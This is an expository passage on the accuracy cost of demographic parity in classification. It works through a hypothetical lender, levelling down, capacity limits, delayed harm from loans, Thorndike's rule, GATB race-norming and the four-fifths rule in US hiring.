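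Zeng and colleagues worked out how large this additional loss must be. They derived a *minimax* lower bound, which describes the best that any learning method can guarantee when it faces the least favorable data of a given type. They compare a classifier learned from n people with the most accurate classifier that satisfies the same parity limit. When the limit forces the thresholds away from one half, the expected shortfall is at least a constant times:

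n^(−(γ + 1)β / (2β + d)) + n^(−(γ + 1) / (2γ))

Here d is the number of features, β describes how smoothly the probability of a positive label varies with them, and a larger γ means fewer people have scores near the thresholds. The left term comes from learning the scores and is present even without a fairness constraint. The right term comes from estimating the groups' thresholds. It disappears when the unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, because both thresholds are then one half and don't need to be estimated.

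The threshold term matters most when γ is greater than 1 + d/(2β), meaning that very few people are near the thresholds. The acceptance rate then hardly changes when the threshold moves, so the lender can't tell from its sample where the threshold should be. This differs from ordinary classification, which a shortage of borderline cases normally makes easier.

In a simulation with two equally likely groups and two features, the shortfall was 4.1 points when the method was trained on 100 people, 1 point with 800 and 0.2 points with 12,800. The average gap between the groups' acceptance rates, which should have been zero, fell from 6.6 points to 2.7 and then to 1. The shortfall includes a penalty for missing parity, so a classifier can't score well by ignoring the constraint. At 100 people, the shortfall from not knowing the population is larger than the 3.2 points that the hypothetical lender,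 which knows its population exactly, loses under parity.

However, the simulation mostly illustrates the cost of learning the scores. With its settings (d = 2, β = 1 and γ = 1), the threshold term shrinks like 1/n and the score-learning term like 1/√n, so the threshold term contributes little to the shortfall at any realistic sample size.

### Estimating the limit from soft labels

A sweep shows the cost of parity for one classifier, but not whether a better classifier would have a lower total error at the same parity gap. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error that any classifier could reach at a given gap. Their method trains no classifier and uses only each person's group and *soft label*, the probability that the person's label is positive.

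Without a fairness constraint, the best possible decision about someone with a soft label of c is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. The lowest achievable error is the average of these probabilities. For the lender, with its four scores as soft labels, this average is 22 percent.

Under parity, Sharma and colleagues have to estimate a separate threshold for each group. They split the people into two sets, because measuring error on the same people used to fit the thresholds would understate it. From the first set they estimate each group's share of the population. The formula that gave the lender its thresholds needs only these shares and a tuning parameter, λ. From the second set they estimate the error and the gap in acceptance rates that these thresholds produce. They vary λ from zero up to the larger group's share to trace the whole curve from no constraint to exact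 parity.

The method assumes that soft labels vary continuously, so that almost nobody is exactly on a threshold. The hypothetical lender breaks this assumption, so it needs a lottery among the people in B with a score of 0.3. Soft labels with only a few possible values, such as the average of three reviewers' opinions, would cause the same problem.

Sharma and colleagues also prove how large a sample is enough for a reliable estimate. To estimate the error to within 5 points with 95 percent probability, their guarantee requires about 34,000 soft labels for measuring errors, plus those needed to set the thresholds. For 1 point, the first number rises to about 860,000. Such guarantees cover the worst case, and the estimates in their experiments varied little between runs. But parity costs only 1 or 2 points on Adult and COMPAS, and the guarantee alone can't confirm a difference that small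 on a dataset of ordinary size.

They tested the method on simulated data, on images that many people had labelled, and on the Adult dataset, each time comparing it with several algorithms that reduce the parity gap. Their curve was below those of the other algorithms, as a limit should be, except for one algorithm that optimizes a different and usually lower bound. They think methods for comparing fair algorithms should close the gap between this limit and the curves those methods estimate.

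The usefulness of the limit depends on the soft labels. For the images, these were averages of people's judgments. For Adult, they were scores from a logistic regression, so the curve shows the lowest error achievable with those scores, provided they are calibrated. A model that extracted more information from the same census records could have a lower error at every parity gap.

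## Whether to accept more people or fewer

For the lender with 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, the most accurate common acceptance rate was 50 percent. Parity at that rate gave B more loans without taking any from A, but only because A was four times as large. With other group sizes, the most accurate common rate can require refusing people who would otherwise get loans.

### How parity can take loans away

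Suppose the lender has the same four scores but 500 applicants from each group. Without a constraint, it still accepts 50 percent of A and 10 percent of B, and its error rate is 22 percent in both groups. The best common rate is again where the average marginal score crosses one half, but the average now weights the two groups equally. Between 10 and 30 percent, the marginal scores are 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B, which average 0.6. Between 30 and 50 percent, they are 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.45, so the best common rate is 30 percent.

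To get there, the lender refuses 100 people in A who have a score of 0.6 and accepts 100 more people in B who have a score of 0.3. The refusals add 20 errors and the acceptances add 40, so accuracy falls by 6 points. The lender could instead leave A's acceptance rate unchanged and raise B's to 50 percent. That means accepting 200 more people in B, which adds 80 errors and lowers accuracy by 8 points.

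*Levelling down* means reaching parity by accepting fewer people from the better-off group, and *levelling up* means reaching it by accepting more from the worse-off group. A common acceptance rate of 30 percent does some of each. Accuracy is 2 points higher than at a rate of 50 percent, but about 60 more people in A who would have repaid are denied loans.

| Rule, with 500 applicants in each group | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Overall error | Extra error |
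|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50% | 10% | 22% | 0 points |
| Parity at 10% | 10% | 10% | 32% | 10 points |
| Parity at 30% | 30% | 30% | 28% | 6 points |
| Parity at 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 8 points |
| At least 30% of each group | 50% | 30% | 26% | 4 points |

The best acceptance rate depends on A's share of the applicants. At rates between 30 and 50 percent, the weighted marginal score is 0.3 plus 0.3 times A's share, which is above one half only if A makes up more than two thirds of the applicants. At rates between 10 and 30 percent, it is 0.3 plus 0.6 times A's share, so the lender stops at 10 percent if A makes up less than a third. Parity then gives nobody in B an additional loan, and four in five of A's borrowers lose theirs.

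### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, found levelling down in the Adult income data. They varied the threshold for each group and kept only the classifiers that no other classifier beat on both accuracy and parity. Among these classifiers, the smaller the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, the lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate.

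Two popular fairness toolkits also narrowed the gap by accepting more women and fewer men. The researchers ran FairLearn's introductory example on Adult, with deeper decision trees than the example uses, and a sample program from IBM's AI Fairness 360 on a German credit dataset. A user could easily miss this effect, because research on fair classifiers usually reports the gap between the groups instead of each group's acceptance rate.

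Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute levelling down to the classifier's least confident decisions, which occur in both groups and can be reversed with the least loss of accuracy. They propose a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires every group to have at least a set acceptance rate. Accepting fewer people from A doesn't help a lender meet this requirement. On the Adult dataset, raising the minimum at first increased only the disadvantaged group's rate. Once that rate matched the advantaged group's, the two rose together, so the classifier reached parity even though the constraint didn't require it.

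Reaching parity by setting a minimum acceptance rate usually lowers accuracy more than using the most accurate common rate. In the Adult dataset, the loss becomes large if the minimum is high, because more than 75 percent of the labels are negative. For the lender with equal groups, a minimum of 50 percent adds 8 points of error, compared with 6 at the most accurate common rate.

A lower minimum can be more accurate than parity, though. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that raising women's acceptance rate to the parity level and leaving men's rate alone was more accurate than ordinary parity. The last row of the table shows why. B's acceptance rate is 30 percent, as it is under parity at 30 percent, but the lender doesn't have to refuse 100 people in A, so accuracy is 2 points higher. The acceptance rates remain 20 points apart, so this option suits only someone who cares more about B's access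 to loans than about equality itself.

Somebody still has to choose the minimum, as with the target rate under parity. Mittelstadt and colleagues want the people responsible for each system to debate what level of harm is acceptable rather than leave the choice to mathematical convenience.

### The case against levelling down

The *levelling-down objection* to egalitarianism is that somebody who values only equality has to count it as an improvement when a gap closes because the better-off lose something and nobody gains. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can reject such a change overall.

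Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the objection to a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first flag more Black patients as high risk, until any further change would lower accuracy too much. They can then close the rest of the gap only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. Doctors would miss more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient would be better off. The 100 refusals in A are similar, because a lender with enough money could make both those loans and the new loans to B.

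Their second argument is about what levelling down expresses. In 1971, the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. The closure treated Black and white residents the same materially, but it showed that the city would rather have no pools than integrated ones. They also argue that levelling down wastes a chance to fix the cause of a gap, for example by collecting better data or paying for more cancer screening.

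Levelling down has also occurred in a deployed system. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement about who sees its ads. The system reduced the disparities that the settlement measures, but it also raised costs for advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

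Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down can be justified in two situations. The first is when a society can't afford to extend an entrenched advantage to everybody. Many US colleges have spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and few could fund every team at that level, so equality requires some cuts. The second is protest. When opponents of same-sex marriage sued Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the question, which gay and lesbian residents understood as support. A developer could similarly hold back a model that works well only for the majority, to force a company to improve it for everyone else.

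Neither justification applies to a lender that can make as many loans as it likes but refuses people in A because that is the most accurate way to close a gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues think most levelling down in machine learning is of this kind, and that developers often don't know it is happening.

One can also explicitly rule out reaching parity by making a group worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality between groups with a baseline below which no group may fall. If A's baseline is its current 50 percent, the lender with equal groups can reach parity only at 50 percent or more, so it loses at least 8 points of accuracy. Replacing equality with another principle doesn't always prevent groups from becoming worse off. Some fairness criteria compare the share of each group above an acceptable standard of living, and *What's Distributive Justice Got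 to Do with It?* (2024) points out that enforcing such a criterion could lower that share in every group.

### When the number of places is fixed

A university with limited places, or a hospital with limited scans, can't choose its acceptance rate. If the original lender, with 800 applicants from A and 200 from B, can fund only 200 loans, parity means accepting 20 percent of each group.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) proves that levelling up and parity lead to the same result when capacity is fixed. If a lender has 200 loans and tries to make the lowest group acceptance rate as high as possible, it will use all of them, because any spare loan could go to the group with the lower rate. If one group still has a higher rate, moving a loan from that group to the other raises the minimum, so the lender keeps moving loans until the rates are equal. *OxonFair*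 (2024), a software toolkit, uses this fact to enforce parity at a chosen capacity. Levelling down in this setting would mean leaving loans unused.

With perfect information, parity at a 20 percent acceptance rate adds no errors. There are 460 repayers and only 200 loans, so the lender has to refuse 260 repayers, or 26 percent of all applicants, with or without parity. Parity requires it to choose 160 people from A, where 400 would repay, and 40 from B, where 60 would. Both base rates are above 20 percent, so each group has enough repayers to fill its share of the loans, and the number of wrong refusals is still 260.

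If the lender had 400 loans to make, parity would require it to give 80 to B, which has only 60 repayers. The lender would make 20 bad loans and refuse 20 more repayers from A, adding 4 points of error compared with the best use of 400 loans.

With the imperfect scores, parity reduces accuracy even at a 20 percent acceptance rate. In total, 240 people in A and 20 in B have a score of 0.9. Without parity, all 200 loans go to people with this score, and 180 of them repay. The 20 defaults and the 280 repayers who are refused make 300 errors. Under parity, B must receive 40 loans but has only 20 people with a score of 0.9, so the other 20 loans go to people in B with a score of 0.3 instead of people in A with a score of 0.9. Each replacement adds an expected 0.6 defaults and 0.6 wrong refusals, or 1.2 errors. The 20 replacements add 24 errors, which raises the error rate from 30 to 32.4 percent.

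The effect of parity on this lender's accuracy depends on how many repayers in B it can identify. B has 30 repayers per 100 applicants, but only 10 per 100 applicants have a score of 0.9, so parity does not reduce accuracy when the lender can accept at most 10 percent of applicants.

Goethals and colleagues also state that accuracy can fall by at most the share of applicants who are replaced by someone else. The bound should be twice as large, because replacing a repayer with a defaulter creates two errors. The lender, for example, replaces 2 percent of its applicants and loses 2.4 points of accuracy. The original bound is correct for recall, since each replacement loses at most one repayer.

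Researchers measured the loss of precision on six datasets at every acceptance rate from 1 to 100 percent, comparing decisions with and without parity that accepted the same number of people. Averaged over these rates, parity lowered precision by 2.5 points on Adult, 2.6 on COMPAS, 0.5 on data about law students and 6.9 on a set of celebrity photographs. The loss varied greatly with the acceptance rate. It was largest at low rates on Adult, COMPAS and the photographs, and at high rates on the law data.

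Earlier researchers had suggested that demographic parity reduces accuracy very little when places are very scarce. Goethals and colleagues found this to be true only when the base rate was far above the capacity and the model was good enough. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that the utility lost by enforcing some fairness definitions under a capacity limit has no upper bound in general, and proposes variants for which the loss is bounded.

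An organization may also be able to add places. Suppose the lender gives 180 of its 200 loans to A, an acceptance rate of 22.5 percent, and 20 to B, the most it can give B without going below a score of 0.9. Another 25 loans for B would raise B's acceptance rate to 22.5 percent without taking any loans from A. Goethals and colleagues observe that adding resources for the disadvantaged group is often politically easier than asking the advantaged group to accept less.

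### Whether acceptance helps

The case for levelling up assumes that people benefit from being accepted, but a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than one who never got the loan. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, study how to choose a fixed number of people to maximize welfare, with extra weight on people who are worse off. In one of their scenarios, a third of the disadvantaged group would lose from being chosen, as when a lender evicts a family that can't repay its mortgage. The best policy in that scenario never accepts more than two thirds of the group, however much weight they give to the worse-off.

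Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) examined this problem in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, using the Federal Reserve's credit data. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if they repay and falls by 150 if they default. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. This cutoff is higher than the borrowers' own interests require, so the bank's loans raise the average score of both groups.

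Parity changes whom the bank accepts. A profit-seeking bank sets the common acceptance rate as the invented lender does, weighting each group by its size, but adjusts the cut-off for the cost of a default. In the simulation, 82 percent of people were white and 18 percent were Black, so profits on additional white borrowers could cover losses on many additional Black borrowers.

With a loss-to-profit ratio of four to one, the common acceptance rate under parity was so high that the average credit score of Black people fell, which Liu and colleagues call *active harm*. At ten to one, the bank lent less to everybody and parity did not cause active harm. The average score never fell without a constraint or under equal opportunity.

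They prove that this can happen whenever the disadvantaged group is small enough and would lose from being accepted at the rate the bank prefers for the other group. When a default cost the invented lender six times what a good loan earned and B made up 20 percent of the applicants, the lender's best common rate was 10 percent, which gave B no additional loans. If B makes up only 5 percent, the weighted marginal score between 10 and 30 percent is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87, just above the cut-off of 0.86, so the lender raises the rate to 30 percent.

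With the score changes from the simulation, a loan raises the credit score of a person with a 0.9 chance of repaying by 52.5 points on average, and lowers the score of a person with a 0.3 chance by 82.5. The average score across all of group B rises by about 5 points at an acceptance rate of 10 percent, but falls by about 11 at 30 percent and by about 28 at 50 percent.

By this measure, levelling down does not harm A either. The 100 people in A with a chance of 0.6 would lose 15 points on average from a loan, so refusing them keeps the group's average score higher than lending to them would. But a loan that pays for training or a car may be worth more to the borrower than the lost points, and the model sets the harm from a refusal to zero.

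Liu and colleagues also considered a bank that underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. Such a bank lends the group too little, so parity is more likely to help. Instead of parity, they suggest setting the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate to raise its average score as much as possible within a limit on the bank's lost profit. The lender would then accept 10 percent of B, as it does without a constraint. This would protect B from bad loans but would not increase its access to credit.

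### Later work on the effects of acceptance

Later research asks whether accepting more people can also benefit the lender once borrowers' circumstances change. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) varies the weight on fairness in the lender's objective and compares the results after one round of loans has changed people's scores. One version of fairness reduces the refusal rate of the worse-off group, and a higher weight on it never lowers any group's acceptance rate. The other reduces the gap between the groups, so it can lower the better-off group's acceptance rate without helping the worse-off group.

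Under the first version, Valdrighi and colleagues consider a lender that ignores fairness. They prove that if people at the lender's break-even point become better customers, on average, after getting a loan than after a refusal, giving fairness some weight can reduce the lender's costs or the worse-off group's refusals without increasing either. Under the second version, the lender's gains in the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its losses in the other group, where it now refuses people who would have become better customers. Levelling down can therefore have a delayed cost for the lender too.

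They also warn that accuracy can be a misleading measure, since it can improve because borrowers are doing worse. Suppose a borrower has a 50 percent chance of repaying, which rises to 60 percent after a repaid loan and falls to 20 percent after a default. On average, the loan lowers the borrower's chance of repaying to 40 percent. But the lender's chance of misjudging this borrower next time also falls, from 50 to 30 percent, because people with a 20 percent chance of repaying are easy to classify.

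*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) claims to refute Liu and colleagues' finding of delayed harm. In its simulations, a lender that aimed for equal outcomes eventually gave a loan to almost everyone in each group. When the lender aimed for equal opportunity, 15 to 26 percent of each group never received one, and the disadvantaged group stopped applying. These results show that a lender can avoid the harm, but Liu and colleagues claimed only that parity causes harm under some conditions, and a simulation with other conditions can't refute that. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) proves that policies that invest in raising people's scores keep the long-run loss from fairness low, though its fairness condition limits the gap in average scores, not in acceptance rates.

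Job candidates can respond to a selection rule before the decision as well as after it. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) models candidates who choose how much effort to put into qualifying for a fixed number of places. When the reward is large, parity tends to make the two groups' efforts more equal, and it sometimes raises the average quality of the people selected. If candidates' qualities were fixed, a constraint could not raise average quality for an employer that already used its information as well as possible. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a related model by Hu and Chen in which parity in a temporary job market leads to lasting equality in the permanent one.

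### Accepting each group in proportion to its success rate

The American psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed a rival to parity in 1971. Instead of accepting every group at the same rate, an institution would accept each group in proportion to the share of its members who would succeed:

r_A / p_A = r_B / p_B

A lender that accepts 50 percent of group A should accept 30 percent of group B, and one that accepts 25 percent of group A should accept 15 percent of group B.

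Imperfect scores led the original lender to accept group A at its base rate but group B at only a third of its base rate. To address this, Thorndike's rule would give B three times as many loans, without requiring equal acceptance rates for the two groups.

The main advantage of Thorndike's rule is that it allows a perfect classifier, whereas parity forces an error rate of at least 4% on the same applicants. With 400 loans, a perfect predictor following Thorndike's rule would make about 348 loans to A and 52 to B, all to repayers. It would make 60 errors, the fewest possible with that many loans, compared with 100 under parity. With 200 loans, the two rules produce the same number of errors, because parity adds none to the minimum.

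The lender with imperfect scores also saves accuracy. If it accepts 50 percent of A and 30 percent of B, it makes 40 more loans to people in B with a score of 0.3. These loans add 16 errors, or 1.6 percentage points, which is half of what parity adds at its best common rate.

In return, access is unequal under the rule, with B's acceptance rate three fifths of A's. Repayers' chances also differ. The lender accepts 78 percent of repayers in A but only 50 percent in B, because the additional loans to B go to people the lender can't distinguish by score.

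The rule is also inconsistent when applied to refusals. If it is fair to accept groups in proportion to their repayers, it seems equally fair to refuse them in proportion to their defaulters. But with 400 loans, accepting in proportion to repayers gives acceptance rates of 43.5 percent for A and 26.1 percent for B, while refusing in proportion to defaulters gives 44.4 and 22.2 percent. The two methods agree only if the number of loans equals the number of repayers.

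Unlike parity, Thorndike's rule depends on the labels, so an auditor can't check it without knowing how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. If the records understate B's base rate by a quarter, the rule also cuts B's acceptance rate by a quarter relative to A's.

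## Equal referral and the four-fifths rule in US hiring

In the 1980s, US state employment offices used a selection rule close to demographic parity. They ranked job seekers by their aptitude test scores relative to others in the same racial group, and referred the highest-ranked people to employers. Congress outlawed this method in 1991. Federal agencies still treated a large gap between groups' selection rates as a sign of discrimination, so employers had a reason to narrow such gaps but could not adjust anyone's score to do it.

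### Percentiles within each group

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) is a set of tests that the US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supplied to state employment offices. By 1980 the service had concluded that the GATB predicted performance in almost every job, and it wanted employers to use it widely. But it feared that the law would deter them, as Gottfredson recounts in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994). In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court had held that a test that disproportionately excludes one racial group is unlawful, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can show that it relates to the job. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and they call treating people differently because of their group *disparate treatment*. On average, Black job seekers scored about one standard deviation below white job seekers on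 the GATB, and Hispanic job seekers scored about half a standard deviation below.

The service solved this by converting the scores. An office first combined a person's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then looked up each score in a table for Black, Hispanic or all other test takers to find the person's percentile within that group. For a family that included many skilled jobs, a score of 300 became a percentile of 79 for a Black job seeker, 62 for a Hispanic one and 38 for anyone else. The office referred people in order of percentile.

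Applying one cut-off to within-group percentiles is the same as setting a separate threshold on the original score for each group, which is the most accurate way to reach parity. It gives exactly equal rates only if the applicants resemble the samples of employed workers used to build the percentile tables. A committee of the National Research Council later tested the conversion on workers in 72 jobs, using a cut-off that passed half of the non-minority workers. In the median job, it passed 55 percent of the minority workers.

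The offices gave employers the percentiles without telling them anyone's group, and did not tell job seekers that the tables differed. When the Justice Department learned of the practice, it threatened to sue for reverse discrimination. In 1986 the two departments agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until the committee had reviewed it. The committee published its final report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, in 1989.

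### The dispute over productivity

The conversion sacrifices little accuracy if the test is a weak predictor of job performance. The committee estimated that the GATB's *validity*, its correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance, averaged 0.30 after correcting for the unreliability of the ratings. Validity was between 0.2 and 0.4 for about 90 percent of the jobs. The Employment Service had assumed the test was more useful, and the committee criticized the agency for overstating the gains.

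The National Academies chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* compares referral rules under assumptions drawn from the smaller set of studies that reported results by race: the average minority score was 0.9 standard deviations below the majority's, minority applicants were 30 percent of the total, and employers were referred the top 20 percent of majority applicants. Ranking by unadjusted score would refer 4 percent of minority applicants. Ranking by percentile within each group would refer 20 percent, and would lower the correlation between the ranking and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20.

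The average performance of the people selected is proportional to that correlation, and the loss from a lower correlation grows with the employer's selectivity. If the employer takes the top third of applicants, a fall of 0.02 lowers average performance by about 0.02 standard deviations. If it takes one in twenty, the loss is about 0.04. The committee also considered the possibility, suggested by some of its data, that the test slightly overpredicts how well Black workers perform. In that case the correlation falls from 0.23 to 0.18, and an employer that takes one applicant in twenty loses about 0.10 standard deviations. The committee called the loss trivial when one applicant in three gets a job but acknowledged that it could matter to a more selective employer.

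Gottfredson and other critics said the committee had underestimated the test's validity by assuming unrealistically reliable supervisor ratings and by not correcting for the narrower range of scores among people who already have jobs. If the validity is higher, adjusting scores loses more accuracy, and the committee's main argument for adjusting them is weaker.

### Capable workers whom the test screened out

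That argument starts from the difference between test scores and job performance. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.3, the groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart, and a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. The test is then unbiased in the usual technical sense, but the expected gap in job performance is only 0.3 standard deviations, less than a third of the gap in scores.

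For two equally good workers, one from each group, the expected gap in test scores is the whole gap m minus the part that their difference in performance would explain. With validity v, the groups differ in performance by v × m, and each unit of performance goes with v units of test score, so the gap that remains is:

(1 − v²) × m

At a validity of 0.3, the average score gap between majority and minority workers who would do the job equally well is 0.91 standard deviations. If an office refers the top 20 percent of majority applicants by unadjusted score, a majority worker of average ability has a 19 percent chance of referral, while a minority worker who would do the job as well has a 3 percent chance.

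The committee accepted that the errors follow from low scores and would affect low scorers of any race. It still concluded that "the inadequacies of the technology should not fall more heavily" on groups already burdened by discrimination. It recommended adjustments that give good workers in each group about the same chance of referral. Adding (1 − v²) × m to each minority score does this, where v is the test's validity and m is the gap between the groups' mean scores. Equally good workers then have the same distribution of test scores in each group, which satisfies equalized odds. The percentile conversion adds all of m. Because the test's validity is low, the two adjustments are nearly equal, and the committee expected them to refer 19 and 20 percent of minority applicants, respectively. As validity approaches 1, the first adjustment shrinks to zero while the percentile conversion stays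 the same.

The committee illustrated the argument with data on 136 carpenters who had taken the test and whose supervisors had rated their work. Gottfredson used the same data to dispute the argument, simulating an adjustment that gives good Black workers the same chance of passing as good white workers.

| | White | Black | Black, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass | 60 | 8 | 14 |
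| Good workers who fail | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor workers who pass | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Poor workers who fail | 11 | 24 | 12 |
| Base rate | 78% | 36% | 36% |
| Acceptance rate | 76% | 29% | 69% |
| Total error | 22% | 29% | 42% |

The committee's case for the adjustment is that, without it, half of the good Black carpenters fail, compared with 15 percent of the good white ones. After the adjustment, 6 more good Black carpenters pass, along with 12 more poor ones, and more than half of the Black carpenters who pass are poor workers. Errors among all 136 carpenters rise from 33 to 39, which raises the error rate by 4.4 percentage points.

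Most of the new errors arise because the cut-off passes three quarters of the white carpenters. Raising the Black acceptance rate to 69 percent means passing 31 people when the group has only 16 good workers, so at least 15 must be false positives, however good the test is. An office that referred 20 percent of each group would stay below both base rates, and equal referral would not force any false positives. The example is very small, with arbitrary cut-offs and workers already in the job, so the exact percentages are weak evidence for either side.

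Gottfredson's other objection is about who benefits. The committee justified the adjustment by pointing to capable people with low scores, but every Black and Hispanic applicant received it. Because offices refer people from the top down, the minority applicants who already had the highest scores benefit first. She also argued that the committee gave no weight to the majority applicants whom the adjustment displaces.

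The committee had tried to address the last point with a "combined rules" plan, under which an office refers everyone who qualifies under either the unadjusted or the adjusted ranking. In its example, an employer with two vacancies asks to see four people and gets six. No majority applicant loses a referral, though each faces more competition for the two jobs.

### The ban of 1991

The Department of Labor suspended the programme. By then the committee's idea of fairness had entered the legislative record of a civil rights bill that President George H. W. Bush vetoed in 1990. According to Gottfredson, the sponsors of the next bill, who were already denying that it would lead to quotas, agreed to ban score adjustments to get it passed.

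Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it unlawful, when selecting or referring people for jobs or promotion, to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores, or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban therefore covers group-specific cut-offs, which achieve parity with the least loss of accuracy. It would also apply to an employer that ranked applicants with a machine-learning score and set a separate threshold for each group, if the score counts as an employment-related test.

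Some personnel psychologists then turned to *banding*, which treats scores as equal when the difference between them could easily be due to measurement error. An employer may choose freely within a band, and in the version that narrows racial gaps most, it chooses minority applicants first. On one widely used test, Gottfredson calculated a band 0.96 standard deviations wide, nearly as wide as the average gap between Black and white test takers. She regarded banding as race-norming with a new technical justification.

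### The four-fifths rule

The ban did not affect the older law on disparate impact, so employers still needed to know how large a gap in selection rates would put them at legal risk. The usual threshold comes from the *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 1978). The EEOC, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted the guidelines jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

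If a company hires 50 percent of the men who apply, it meets the four-fifths rule by hiring at least 40 percent of the women. If it hires a smaller share of women, it may still avoid liability by showing that its test is valid for the job. Even if it meets the rule, agencies can act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant.

The four-fifths rule limits how far apart groups' selection rates can be but does not set the rates themselves. Selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, 30 and 24 percent, and 10 and 8 percent all meet it. Because the rule uses the ratio of the rates, the permitted gap shrinks as the rates fall. A gap of 10 percentage points passes at 50 and 40 percent but fails at 20 and 10 percent.

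The four-fifths rule is also unreliable in small samples. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, simulated hiring from groups that did not differ and found that the rule often indicated adverse impact anyway. If every applicant in two groups of 100 has a one-in-five chance of being hired, one group's hiring rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 40 percent of the time.

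Hiring law doesn't apply to the invented lender, but we can use the example to see how much accuracy a four-fifths tolerance saves compared with exact parity. Without a constraint, the lender with perfect information accepts 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The ratio is 0.6, below the required 0.8, so the lender fails the test despite making no mistakes. To pass while still accepting 50 percent of A, it has to accept 40 percent of B, which means making 20 loans to people who will default. This lowers accuracy by 2 points, compared with 4 under exact parity.

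The lender with four scores starts with acceptance rates of 50 percent for A and 10 percent for B. It can meet the four-fifths rule by raising B's rate to 40 percent, which adds 60 loans to people with a score of 0.3. Each of these loans adds 0.4 errors on average, for a total of 24 errors, or 2.4 points of accuracy, compared with 3.2 under parity. If the lender met the rule at 30 and 24 percent instead, it would lose 4.3 points, more than exact parity loses at its best common rate.

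### The cost of closing part of a gap

The first lender closes half of its gap, which adds half as much error as closing all of it would. The second closes three quarters of its gap, which adds three quarters as much. The added error is proportional to the share of the gap closed because every decision that either lender changes adds the same amount of error.

Partial parity lowers accuracy much less when many people have scores near one half. Suppose two groups of equal size have acceptance rates of 50 and 30 percent, and 2 percent of each group fall in every 0.01 of score near the cut-off. Raising the lower rate to 40 percent then means moving that group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.45. Accepting a person with score s adds |1 − 2s| expected errors, which averages 0.05 over this range. The newly accepted people are 10 percent of the group, so the group's accuracy falls by half a percentage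 point. Lowering the other group's rate to 40 percent reduces its accuracy by the same amount, so exact parity lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points.

Now suppose the lender closes only 10 of the 20 points. The thresholds move half as far, so half as many decisions change, and each change adds on average half as much error. The total is a quarter of what it was, about 0.13 points. If a share k of each group falls in each unit of score (here k = 2), closing a gap of size g costs:

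extra error = g² / (4k)

Meeting the four-fifths rule in this example, at rates of 45 and 36 percent, costs about 0.15 points.

The GATB was close to this case. The committee calculated that, at a validity of 0.3, a person at the 16th percentile has a 38 percent chance of being an above-average worker, and a person at the 84th percentile has a 62 percent chance. Only about one person in twenty has a chance below 27 or above 73 percent. Suppose an employer counts workers as good if they would do better than the average majority worker, and accepts everybody with a better than even chance of being good. If the average minority score is one standard deviation below the majority's, the employer accepts 50 percent of the majority and 16 percent of the minority. Raising the minority rate to 50 percent increases the error rate by 4.6 percentage points among minority applicants, or by 1.4 points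 overall if the minority is 30 percent of applicants. Closing half of the 34-point gap increases the overall error rate by about 0.4 points, a little over a quarter as much.

| Case | Gap without a constraint | Extra error at parity | Extra error at four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender with perfect information | 20 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Lender with four scores | 40 points | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
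| Scores spread evenly near one half | 20 points | 0.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Test with a validity of 0.3 | 34 points | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |

The accuracy loss depends on the test's validity, which is disputed. If the validity were 0.5, more scores would be far from one half, and parity in the last row would reduce accuracy by about 2.5 points instead of 1.4.

For any calibrated scores, closing half of a gap in referral rates in the most accurate way reduces accuracy by at most half as much as closing all of it. Zeng and colleagues proved that this holds because each further point closed reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

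### Methods that do not see the group

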